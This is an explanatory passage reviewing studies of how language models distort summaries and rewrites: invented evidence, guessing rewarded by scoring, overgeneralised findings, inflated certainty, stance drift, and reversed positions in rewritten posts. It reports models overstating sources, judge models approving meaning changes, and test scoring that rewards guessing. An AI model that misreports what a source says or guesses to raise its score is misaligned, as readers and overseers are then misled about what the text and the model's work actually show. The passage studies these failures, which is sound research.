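The library example illustrates how stored knowledge might produce an invented claim. Essays against library fines usually cite research, so the phrase "studies show" is common in them. After generating the statement that fines should end, a model trained on many such essays may give that phrase a high probability, even though this author cites no studies. The result would be claim (b), "Studies show that ending fines increases borrowing". This kind of error distorts an unusual argument more, because the argument differs more from the familiar one.

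This is only an illustration. Song et al. and Zahraei et al. measured how models changed names and claims already in the source, not how often models added new evidence. The near-zero gap on political and moral questions suggests that a model would report this author's position correctly, but it could still add an argument the author never made.

Someone could test this explanation by replacing the library and its fines with an imaginary institution and charge while keeping the essay's reasoning the same. If "studies show" then appeared in fewer summaries, stored knowledge about library fines would be the likely source of the phrase.

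### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models guess because their training and testing reward guessing. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model should be expected to get at least about 20% of all the birthdays wrong after the first stage of training, even if the text contains no errors.

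Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know. But most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, then:

expected score for answering = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

When a test gives no credit for "I don't know" and no penalty for a wrong answer, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses nine, and "I don't know" scores zero. A guess with a 60% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3, and guessing scores better than "I don't know" on average only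 when the chance of being right is above 90%.

This argument applies less directly to summaries, because the information is in the prompt and the model doesn't need to recall it. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper on hallucination, points out that an earlier version of the theory covers only text generated without a prompt. The 2025 version includes prompts, and it can handle long answers by counting any answer that contains a falsehood as wrong. But an invented claim such as (b) may be true, in which case it wouldn't make the answer wrong.

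A summary can also avoid a doubtful claim without admitting ignorance, by leaving it out. If the score measures only coverage, adding a doubtful claim can raise the score but never lower it, so the incentive to guess is the same as in a question test. If the score measures precision, an unsupported claim lowers it. The argument that scoring encourages guessing therefore applies to summaries only if developers reward completeness more than they penalise invention. The survey of tests does not show whether they do, because none of the ten is mainly about summaries.

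Kalai and colleagues also give an example of an error that contradicts the prompt. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 returned either 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. They attribute this mainly to the model's poor handling of letters, since it receives words as tokens such as "EEP", and note that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 counts correctly. A summary that contradicts the essay may similarly come from a failure to process the text, in which case rewarding "I don't know" would not necessarily help.

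The scoring argument is mathematically sound, but applying it to invented claims in summaries is conjecture. The argument fits Patel's case better, because ChatGPT could not open Patel's article, and Kalai and colleagues note that a model with a search tool still gains by guessing when the search fails.

### What preference training rewards

Many developers also train models on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one as better. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less so. People or models that don't check summaries against the source may prefer one that reads well and looks complete, even if some of it is invented. None of the experiments described here tests this directly, but several show that the choice of preferred answers affects faithfulness.

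Zahraei and colleagues measured the faithfulness of the open model Tulu 3 70B at different stages of its training. The gap in faithfulness between texts that agreed with the model's stored knowledge and texts that conflicted with it was 4.2 percentage points before DPO and 31.2 points afterwards. On the sensitive subjects, the share of conflicting texts the model reported faithfully fell from 91% to 36%, while the share of summaries that silently reversed the claim rose from 6% to 47%.

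They then ran experiments on smaller models to find out why. Removing the safety examples from the training data raised faithfulness on sensitive subjects by 7.5 points after DPO. In another experiment, they rebuilt the pairs so that a faithful summary of a conflicting text was always the preferred answer. The gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points, so the pairs caused a large part of it. The researchers caution that these results don't show whether DPO itself is a cause, since another method might have the same effect with the same pairs.

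The preferences examined did not favour unfaithful summaries overall. A separate model, trained to predict which answers people or other models would prefer, chose the faithful response in 97% of pairs on political, moral and unsettled scientific questions and in 79% of pairs on sensitive ones. Preference training therefore seems most likely to distort a summary when the essay makes a claim that the model's training discourages, such as a false claim about health. It is unlikely to distort a summary of an essay on library fines.

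Preference training can also reduce invented claims. *Advancing Speech Summarization in Multi-modal LLMs with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model that learned to summarise recordings by imitating a larger one. Some of its outputs contained repetition or hallucinations, but the larger model scored them highly. The researchers then generated pairs of summaries, had GPT-4.1 choose the better one in each pair, and trained the model on those choices with DPO, after which hallucinations became less common.

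A model may also add background because it was trained to help users, as Vectara suspected of DeepSeek-R1. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) reports evidence of a trade-off between following instructions and staying faithful to a source. Training the chat model Vicuna-7B on tasks that depend on a supplied text lowered its scores for following instructions. The scores fell even among answers of similar length, so shorter replies did not explain the drop. Vicuna-7B is a small, early model, and the experiment does not show that training a model to be more helpful makes it invent claims.

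### Errors near the end of a summary

As a summary gets longer, the model's own earlier words make up more of the text it uses to predict the next token. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, tested whether later parts of a summary are less faithful. They had four models summarise texts of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They split the summaries into atomic claims and used an entailment model to score each claim against every sentence of the source. They divided each summary into five equal parts and averaged the scores in each part. The table gives results for two of the models on Wikipedia articles, with summaries up to 30% of the article's length.

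| Model and article length | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 1,000 tokens | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8,000 tokens | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Mistral 7B, 1,000 tokens | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Mistral 7B, 8,000 tokens | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

Scores for Llama, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini fell towards the end of their summaries, while Mistral's showed no steady decline. Part of the fall could come from the checker, which can miss support spread across several source sentences. But Yang and colleagues also scored human-written summaries of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, and those scores dipped in the middle and recovered by the end, so the checker does not give every ending a lower score.

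The researchers suggest that attention is responsible. As the summary grew, attention shifted from the source towards the text already generated in three of the four models, but stayed about even in Mistral. This is a correlation across few models, so other differences between Mistral and the rest could explain the result.

Yang and colleagues also tried several ways of improving Llama's summaries of 7,000-token articles. Summarising an article in sections and then merging the results reduced the gap between the last fifth and the average of the rest from 10.3 points to 2.0. This method changes the length of both the source and the output at each step, so the result doesn't isolate attention as the cause. Another method, AdaCAD, adjusts the choice of tokens to favour the prompt over stored knowledge. It raised the scores of the first four fifths but left the last unchanged at 0.64. The errors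 at the end may therefore have a cause other than competition with stored knowledge, although a single test on one model is weak evidence for that.

Three of the four models also became less faithful towards the end of short summaries (100 to 200 words), including summaries of texts of only 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words. The drop was smaller than in long summaries, but it could still affect a short summary of a short essay.

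## Do summaries claim more than the author did?

Some qualifications limit which people, times or cases a claim covers, as "late" does in "end late fines". Others limit how certain it is, as "may" and "suggests" do. A summary can lose either kind by leaving out a word or replacing it with a stronger one, and the sentence will still read naturally.

One way to check whether a new version of a text claims more than the source is to look for a situation that the source allows and the new version rules out (Kaliutau, 2026, *Same Change, Different Meaning*). For example, the essay on library fines lets the library charge for a lost book. The faulty summary turns "end late fines" into "stop charging for anything", which rules out that charge.

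### Three ways to broaden a finding

Most of the evidence on lost scope comes from summaries of scientific texts. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) looked for three changes between a scientific text and a model's summary of it. The table gives a shortened example of each.

| Change | Original abstract | Model's summary |
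|---|---|---|
| From the people studied to a whole category | Among patients having a hip or knee replaced, those on aspirin had more blood clots within 90 days than those on enoxaparin | Enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin in preventing clots after these operations (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| From past to present tense | Caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" extra heartbeats than avoiding caffeine | Caffeinated coffee "does not significantly increase" extra heartbeats (ChatGPT-3.5) |
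| From description to recommendation | The findings "have immediate implications for government communicators" | Government communicators "should consider using more formal communication designs" (Claude 2) |

The first change produces what linguists call a generic, a statement about a whole category without a number or a word like "some" or "most". For example, "Children like sweets" could mean some, most or all children. The second change turns a report of what happened in one group of people into a statement about people in general. The third adds advice that the researchers may have left out because their evidence did not justify it.

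Two coders labelled a text "generalised" if its account of the results contained at least one generic, present-tense or advisory claim, and "restricted" if it contained none. A third person, who did not know where the texts came from, labelled 100 of them and mostly agreed. A generalised summary of a restricted text counted as an overgeneralisation. Peters and Chin-Yee judged only whether the broader claim went beyond the original, not whether it was true.

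This method would miss the error in the library summary. The essay already contains a generic claim ("Fines keep poorer families away") and a recommendation, so the coders would label it "generalised", and no summary could then count as overgeneralising it. The same problem affects some of the study's own texts. Of the 100 abstracts from general science journals such as *Nature* and *Science*, 88 were already generalised, as were 91 of GPT-4 Turbo's summaries of them. For 100 medical abstracts, the number rose from 20 in the originals to 50 in the summaries. The published rates therefore mostly describe summaries of cautious medical writing. For an essay, a checker would have to compare the scope of each claim separately.

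### Ten models and 4,900 summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,300 summaries of 200 abstracts and 600 summaries of 100 full medical articles. They report most results as odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Across all ten models, the odds that a summary contained a generalised conclusion were twice the odds that an abstract did.

The table shows how many of the 100 medical abstracts and how many of each model's summaries of them were generalised. The last column gives the results for a prompt with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

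| Text | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | |
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

The study's highest rate is in the last row, where Llama 3.3 was asked to be accurate and broadened 73 of the 100 abstracts. Only 80 were restricted to begin with, so it broadened 91% of those it could have.

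Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tend to generalise more than older ones. The comparison between Llama 2 and Llama 3.3 supports this, as do the three Claude models, whose counts rise from 19 to 31 to 40. But ChatGPT-4.5, the newest OpenAI model in the study, did better than GPT-4 Turbo. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, but did not test, that people who rate answers during training prefer confident, widely applicable ones.

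They recommend Claude for summarising science because none of its three versions differed significantly from the original abstracts. That is fair for Claude 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the case for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is weaker. Its summaries were generalised twice as often as the abstracts. ChatGPT-4.5, whose summaries did differ significantly from the abstracts, produced only one more generalised summary than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

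Asking for accuracy made generalised conclusions more likely for every model tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Overall, it nearly doubled the odds of such a conclusion (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26 times). Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people who are told not to think of a pink elephant and then can't stop. Another possible explanation is that the request led models to write longer summaries, which have more room for a broad claim. The study used only one wording of the request, so other wordings may not have the same effect.

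The odds of a generalised conclusion were also 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, and at 0 the model nearly always takes the most probable one. If half of the summaries had a generalised conclusion at 0.7, about 19% would have one at 0. Many chatbots don't let users change this setting.

For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had expert summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. The ratio of frequencies is smaller than the ratio of odds. For example, if 30% of the experts' summaries were generalised, about 68% of the models' would be, a little over twice the share.

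*Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Utrecht University's press statement on the study, nevertheless describes chatbots as "nearly five times as likely" to generalise. It also reports "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases, although the researchers measured only whether conclusions were broader than the original. People evidently also drop qualifications when they summarise research.

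### Is a broader claim always an error?

Matt Grawitch, who writes a newsletter on AI and human decision-making, accepts that the models' wording departs from the source but doubts that every departure is an error. He argues in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that what counts as a mistake depends on what a summary is for. Abstracts are short, cautious and easy to defend, but readers expect a summary to help them make sense of a finding, which takes some interpretation. Researchers themselves interpret freely in their discussion sections. Grawitch objects that the study offers no way to tell an exaggeration from a reasonable inference.

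Some of the study's own examples support this. One abstract described its results as "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet" for patients with heart disease. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summary stated that doctors should consider it a preferred diet for such patients. The summary turned a description into a recommendation, but it went only a little further than the abstract.

Every summary leaves something out, but Spitale and Germani (2026) argue in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research* that the amount removed matters less than whether a reader can recover the missing context. "In one trial, patients on aspirin had more clots" leaves out the 90 days, but it mentions a trial, so the reader knows there are details to look up. "Enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin" doesn't mention one. Brevity also doesn't explain changing "was effective" to "is effective", since both have two words.

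Human summaries provide a better test of the objection. The experts at *Journal Watch* also had to shorten the articles, yet their summaries were not significantly more generalised than the originals. Shortening a medical paper therefore doesn't force a writer to broaden its conclusions. Grawitch replies that *Journal Watch* summaries are a special kind, written for doctors, and Peters and Chin-Yee agree that a university press office might exaggerate more.

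News stories are closer to what Grawitch has in mind. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite scientific findings in the style of *The New York Times*. The certainty of the finding changed in 44% to 75% of the five main models' versions, but in only 24% of real news texts about the same findings. The comparison isn't controlled, because the journalists were not following the same instructions, but it suggests that writing for the general public accounts for only part of the models' changes in certainty.

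Abstracts may also be a less cautious baseline than Grawitch assumes. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had a language model rate the strength of the main claim in different parts of research articles. Outside the social sciences and humanities, the claim tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. If the model's ratings are right, the medical abstracts in Peters and Chin-Yee's study probably already made stronger claims than the articles' discussion sections before any chatbot summarised them.

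Readers also differ in how cautiously they interpret broad claims. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 18 research conclusions, worded in different ways, to 192 laypeople and 240 people with advanced degrees. Laypeople judged the generic versions to be more widely applicable and more credible than most scientists did, and ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated them higher still. A sentence that a researcher reads as "this usually works" may therefore mean "this works for everyone" to another reader.

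Grawitch is right that the published rates do not measure how often summaries mislead people. But the objection is much weaker when a reader wants to assess an essay, because they need to know what the author claimed and can interpret it afterwards.

### Models of 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated Peters and Chin-Yee's full study on 2026 models. Grawitch tried their three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using their own paper as the text, and the same generalisations did not reliably appear. One paper is too few to show that the problem has gone away, as Grawitch acknowledges, and larger studies of related errors suggest it hasn't.

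Belem and colleagues tested whether models change the certainty of a claim, rather than its scope. Models rewrote 397 sentences from scientific papers and 800 from X-ray reports, and a judge model, GPT-5.4-mini, labelled which version of each sentence was more certain. Even when asked only to paraphrase a scientific finding, models changed its certainty in 38% to 64% of cases. Most of the models raised it more often than they lowered it.

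Larger models had the same problem, but not always in the same direction. In the news task, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of findings, making 32% of all findings more certain. GPT-5.4 changed 46% and made 15% more certain, so it weakened claims about twice as often as it strengthened them.

The researchers also tested whole texts, including summaries of academic abstracts. Between 11% and 23% of the claims became more certain, depending on the model, and only 2% to 4% became less certain. These figures are the most relevant to summaries of essays, but also the least reliable, because the researchers had not checked the judge's verdicts on whole texts against human verdicts. People find certainty hard to judge too, and human raters in the sentence test agreed with each other only weakly.

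The models in this study distorted certainty more at a temperature of 0, which contradicts Peters and Chin-Yee's result. The two studies tested different models and measured different kinds of change, so the reason for the conflict isn't clear. Instructions to preserve meaning and certainty reduced the distortion, unlike the request for accuracy in the earlier study. The researchers also asked the models whether they agreed with each finding and found no meaningful link between agreement and distortion, so models don't seem to exaggerate mainly the claims they agree with.

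When language models change the certainty of findings in medical notes, they almost always make them sound more certain. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) tested three models on summarising clinical text and rewriting it for patients. The models turned roughly two in five of the uncertain findings they kept into definite ones. Smaller changes in certainty and added caution together affected fewer than 8%.

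Writing a research report from many sources is harder than summarizing a short essay, but such reports show how the newest models behave. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) had a judge model compare each report's conclusions with the documents it cited. The judge flagged material overstatements in 25% to 27% of conclusions by GPT-5.6 Sol, 45% to 54% by Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% by Gemini Deep Research, depending on the set of questions. A human rater confirmed only 62% of the judge's flags, so the true rates may be lower.

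The models overstated their sources partly because they had hardly read them. Claude Sonnet 5 opened just 2% of the pages it cited and otherwise relied on search results. But when the researchers gave it the full documents, 51% of its conclusions were still overstated, down from 61%.

A model that overstates a paper's findings may be able to recognise the overstatement. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked six leading systems whether anyone had already studied certain research questions. They overstated what related papers had established, but recognised most of these overstatements when asked to check the papers separately. GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of 40 open questions to be unstudied, but said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers.

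### Why a second model may approve the change

A checker has to notice a single altered word in a text where nearly every other word has changed too. Kaliutau measured how much harder this rewording makes the task, using 80 short passages that each had one planted change of certainty, frequency or precision, such as "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent". Each passage appeared in two forms. In one, the planted change was the only difference from the source. In the other, Gemma 4 31B had copied the altered sentence exactly and reworded everything else.

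Four judge models then decided whether each version preserved the meaning of the source. They should have rejected every version. In a third condition, the judges saw the reworded versions again with a checklist covering qualifications, frequency, scope and similar details. The table shows the share of altered passages that each judge wrongly approved.

| Judge | Only the planted change | Everything else reworded | Reworded, with checklist |
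|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

Rewording raised the rate of wrong approvals by 23 to 60 percentage points. In the paired comparisons, no judge rejected a reworded passage after approving the same change on its own. In one case, DeepSeek rejected a change from "often" to "always" in "we often mistake familiarity for understanding". When the rest of the passage was also reworded, DeepSeek identified the change but approved it as a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift".

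Kaliutau planted the errors, so the results do not show how often models make them. The rewording also changed the meaning in other ways in 20 of the 24 passages that Kaliutau had reviewed. Those changes should have given the judges more reasons to reject the passages, which makes the approvals worse mistakes. The four judges are fairly small models, and stronger ones may do better. Still, a summary rewords almost everything, so a second chatbot that is asked only whether the summary keeps the essay's meaning could easily approve "stop charging for anything".

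### What a stronger claim does to an argument

Exaggerating one sentence of a news report usually leaves the rest accurate. If "most members voted to end late fines" becomes "all members" in a report on the town council, the outcome of the vote is still right. Exaggeration does more harm in an argument, because premises that support a conclusion may not support a stronger one.

The library essay's reason for ending late fines is that they keep poorer families away. That isn't a reason to end all charges, because nothing in the essay suggests that paying for a lost book keeps anyone away. Someone who reads only the summary will find a gap in the reasoning that isn't in the essay.

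The stronger conclusion is also easier to refute. Ending all charges includes ending late fines, so any objection to ending late fines also applies to it. It faces further objections as well. For example, a critic could point out that readers who never pay for lost books have little reason to return them. That is a good objection to the summary's version, but the author avoids it by keeping the charge for lost books.

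If a summary exaggerates a premise instead, the conclusion still follows, but the premise becomes harder to defend. Suppose the author had written that fines keep some poorer families away, and the summary dropped the word "some". A critic could then reject the whole argument by citing figures that show most poorer families still use the library. Those figures would not refute the author's own premise, and "some" is enough for the argument because the town pays for the library so that everyone can read.

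## Do models change the author's position or the purpose of the essay?

An author's stance is their position for, against or neutral towards a proposition, together with how strongly they hold it. A summary can put the author on the wrong side or get the strength wrong. It can also get both right and give the wrong reason. The library essay supports the proposition that the library should end late fines, and a summary could misreport it in any of these ways:

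- The author wants the library to keep late fines (wrong side).
- The author thinks the library might consider ending late fines (wrong strength).
- The author wants the library to end late fines because they raise so little money (wrong reason).

The faulty summary makes the last kind of change, turning an argument about access into one about revenue. Most research looks at which side an author takes and how strongly, which are easier to measure.

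### Writing an argument and reading it back

Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Stance Drift*, measured how often a stance survives when one model call puts it into words and another reads it back. They took 112 propositions from a collection of debate topics, such as "We should increase fuel tax". Each trial had two steps:

1. A model received a proposition and one of five stances: agree strongly, agree, neutral, disagree or disagree strongly. It wrote an argument of up to 100 words for that stance, without naming the stance.
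2. A second call to the same model, with no access to the first, received the proposition and the argument. It chose which of the five stances the argument took.

The researchers ran 100 trials for each stance on each proposition, or about 56,000 arguments per model, and tested nine models. The success rate for a stance is the share of trials in which the second call returned the stance given to the first. The average over all stances and propositions is the stance preservation rate. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 it works out as:

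(0.996 + 0.147 + 0.703 + 0.136 + 0.982) ÷ 5 = 0.593

The nine models scored between 0.438 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and 0.686 (GPT-4.1). Choosing at random would give 0.2.

GPT-5.4's average hides very large differences between stances. The table shows what happened to each one.

| Stance given | Same stance returned | Stronger | Weaker | Opposite side | Neutral turned into a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
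| Agree strongly | 99.6% | | 0.2% | 0.2% | |
| Agree | 14.7% | 77.7% | 0.0% | 7.6% | |
| Neutral | 70.3% | | | | 29.7% |
| Disagree | 13.6% | 86.3% | 0.0% | 0.1% | |
| Disagree strongly | 98.2% | | 0.8% | 1.1% | |

Averaged over the five stances, GPT-5.4 gave a stronger version of the author's position in 32.8% of trials, an error that Liu and colleagues call polarisation. It turned a neutral stance into a position for or against in another 5.9% and reversed the side in 1.8%. Polarisation therefore accounts for about four-fifths of GPT-5.4's errors.

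### How serious is the loss?

If "agree" and "agree strongly" count as the same answer, as do "disagree" and "disagree strongly", GPT-5.4's score rises from 59% to 92%, and GPT-4.1's from 69% to 95%. GPT-3.5 Turbo still reaches only 68%, because it reversed the side in 18% of trials. So most of the errors by GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1 were about how strongly the author agreed or disagreed.

Some of those mistakes are hard to avoid, because no rule separates "agree" from "agree strongly", and an argument of 100 words has little room to show that its author holds a view only mildly. But difficulty alone should make models weaken a stance about as often as they strengthen it, and Liu and colleagues point out that all nine models strengthened stances more often.

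The results are also difficult to apply to essays because a model wrote each argument. If GPT-5.4 writes a strong argument when it should write a mild one, the trial counts as a failure even if the second call classifies the argument correctly. When a person has written the essay, only the reading step can go wrong.

To separate the two steps, Liu and colleagues asked nine people to classify 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments on the proposition "The use of AI should be abandoned", 20 for each stance. They compared the label most people chose with the stance GPT-5.4 had been given and with GPT-5.4's own reading.

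People read all 20 arguments meant to agree with the proposition as disagreeing with it, so the writing step had failed. One of the arguments began by stating that AI should not be abandoned. For the 20 arguments meant to disagree, the failure was in the reading step, because GPT-5.4 classified them all as strong disagreement while people read them all as ordinary disagreement. Of the 20 arguments meant to be neutral, people judged five not to be neutral, and GPT-5.4 read 13 differently from how people did.

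Individual people matched the majority label 74% of the time, and GPT-5.4 matched it 47%. The comparison favours people somewhat, since each person's answer helped to decide the majority. It also covers only one proposition, which was unusual. Across all 112 propositions, GPT-5.4 reversed "agree" in only 7.6% of trials.

Some of GPT-5.4's readings are also defensible. One argument was that abandoning AI might be "premature", that using it without safeguards would be "reckless", and that it needed strict oversight. Most people classified this as neutral, but GPT-5.4 classified it as disagreeing. A careful reader could reach either answer, since the argument is for regulating AI instead of abandoning it. An essay that weighs two positions before settling on a compromise is similarly ambiguous.

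Liu and colleagues also told GPT-5.4 to check its work from the viewpoint of an impartial reviewer and increased its reasoning effort to medium. Together, these changes raised the preservation rate to 0.775. The success rate for "agree" rose from 15% to 72%, but the rate for "neutral" fell from 70% to 61%. More reasoning seems to have made the model better at preserving degrees of agreement but worse at keeping neutral texts neutral.

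The researchers noticed that reversals were common for propositions with words such as "ban", and that models sometimes mishandled arguments with several negatives. They did not test either pattern systematically. "The library should end late fines" has a similar structure, because an author who is against fines is in favour of the proposition. A question such as "Does the author want late fines to continue?" may be easier for a model to answer correctly.

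### Essays that people wrote with a model

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 to write without a model and 55 to write with GPT-4o mini available to use however they liked. Of those 55, 28 used it little or not at all to produce text, and the other 27 relied on it heavily.

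GPT-4o then labelled each essay as arguing yes, arguing no or staying neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote without a model. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the essays written without a model had been neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would have been.

The researchers randomly assigned people to the two groups, but the people with access to the model chose how much to use it. Those with no firm opinion about money and happiness may have been more willing to let the model write for them, and their essays might have been more neutral even without it. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who did not would avoid this problem, but it would dilute the effect, because 12 of the 55 people with access refused to let the model write any of their essay.

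The heavy users reported that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied as the people who had written alone. If the model did move their essays towards neutrality, these users either did not notice or did not mind much.

### Essays that a model revised

The second experiment avoids the problem that writers who choose to use a model may differ from those who don't. It used 86 essays that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had argued for or against self-driving cars in the style of a newspaper opinion piece, received comments from an expert, and revised the draft. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku so that they could compare each model's revision with the student's own.

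The researchers asked for five kinds of revision, from general improvement to grammar corrections alone. To compare the results, they converted each essay into an embedding, a list of numbers designed to be similar for texts with similar content. The students' revisions moved the embeddings a short way in varied directions, while the models' moved them further and mostly in the same direction, even when the researchers had asked for minimal edits.

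An embedding reflects style as well as content, so this result alone doesn't show that the models changed anyone's position. They certainly changed the style. Even in the minimal edits, they removed 31% to 56% of the pronouns, which makes an essay sound less personal. Individual sentences provide better evidence of a change in position.

One student ended by saying that the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude Haiku, asked to correct only the grammar, changed this to say that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and that America is not ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently. The edit makes three changes:

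- It reverses the comparison of benefits and drawbacks, which was the student's reason.
- It removes "perhaps", so the judgement sounds more certain.
- It adds a condition under which America would be ready, so the student now appears to be waiting for the technology instead of doubting it.

The new version also makes little sense, because a country has less reason to wait if the benefits are at least as great as the drawbacks.

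The prompt may be partly responsible for Haiku's changes. It told the model to correct only the grammar, but it also included the experts' comments, which covered claims and evidence as well as wording. But the embeddings moved even further when the researchers left the comments out, so the comments can't explain the general pattern.

Another student set out the arguments on both sides, granted that both had valid points, and favoured self-driving cars in the end. GPT-5 mini's general revision kept that conclusion but replaced the list of objections with a remark that the technology is imperfect. It also called continued investment "the responsible course". The revision strengthened the student's position and changed the purpose of the passage from weighing both sides to advocating for one.

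Both examples come from rewriting, where a model asked to improve an essay has some freedom to change what it says, and the result replaces the author's words. Summarising allows no such freedom, and a reader can still go back to the essay. Abdulhai and colleagues picked the examples to illustrate the problem, so the examples can't show how often a summary would reverse a judgement. They do show that a model can reverse one while rewording a sentence whose substance it was told to keep, and a summary rewords nearly every sentence.

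The changes also differ in direction. Heavy users of GPT-4o mini produced more neutral essays, the edits to the students' essays tended to favour self-driving cars, and GPT-5.4 made mild positions stronger. A reader therefore cannot correct for these changes by assuming that models always soften what an author says.

### From "climate change hoax" to "climate action"

A study by researchers at Oxford and the Hasso Plattner Institute in Germany was the source of reports in 2026 that AI writing tools had turned climate denial into support for climate action. In the study, *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) told nine models to improve old Twitter posts on six contested topics while keeping the user's "voice and meaning".

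In one post, a user told the United Nations that ice cracking in the summer was "SO ALARMING" and ended with the hashtag #climatechangehoax. Ministral 3 8B, a small open model, rewrote it as a serious post about thinning Arctic ice, with the hashtag #ClimateAction. The original hashtag was the only explicit sign that the post was sarcastic. The model took the rest of the post literally and replaced the hashtag because it didn't fit that reading.

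The researchers counted such reversals using five classifiers, which scored each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing it with labelled examples. They counted a rewrite as a reversal if its combined score fell on the other side of 0.5 from the original's. The table shows reversal rates for four of the models, in the direction that was more common for most models.

| Model | Climate change, against to in favour | Feminism, against to in favour | Atheism, in favour to against |
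|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 57% | 61% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37% | 42% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29% | 36% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 15% | 19% | 2% |

GPT-5.6 Luna, the only one of the nine models without open weights, had the lowest reversal rate on climate change, but it still apparently reversed about one in seven posts by people who rejected climate change. In the opposite direction, the nine models reversed 0.6% to 6.4% of the climate posts.

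The climate figures come from a small sample. Judging by the study's accuracy figures, it included only 26 posts against, each of which every model rewrote 15 times. The researchers also used only posts whose side the classifiers had identified correctly, so any rewrite the classifiers mislabeled counted as a reversal. If the classifiers labeled polished writing as supportive, they would have produced more false reversals among the posts against. The true rates could therefore be lower, although the example about the ice is clearly a reversal.

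The opinions a model expresses don't reliably predict the direction of its changes. Tsirtsis and colleagues also prompted the models for a view on each topic and found only a moderate correlation (0.41) between those views and the models' changes. For instance, the models' answers were favourable to atheism, but their changes tended to push posts against it.

A short sarcastic post is about the hardest kind of text to summarize without changing the author's position. A summary should reverse the position of an 800-word essay much less often, because an essay of that length usually states its position more than once. The risk is higher if the essay is ironic throughout, because a summary that takes it literally will attribute the mocked view to the author.

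The same researchers also examined a feature closer to summarising, the "Explain this post" button on the social network X, which uses the model Grok. They recreated it and tried it on posts about abortion. Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) report in a statement about the study, *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, that Grok was more supportive of posts against abortion than of posts for abortion rights. They removed X's instructions one at a time and traced the difference to a single instruction to "challenge mainstream narratives if necessary". X had published its instructions, but users of most summarising tools cannot see what the company has told the model to do.

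### Political lean in news summaries

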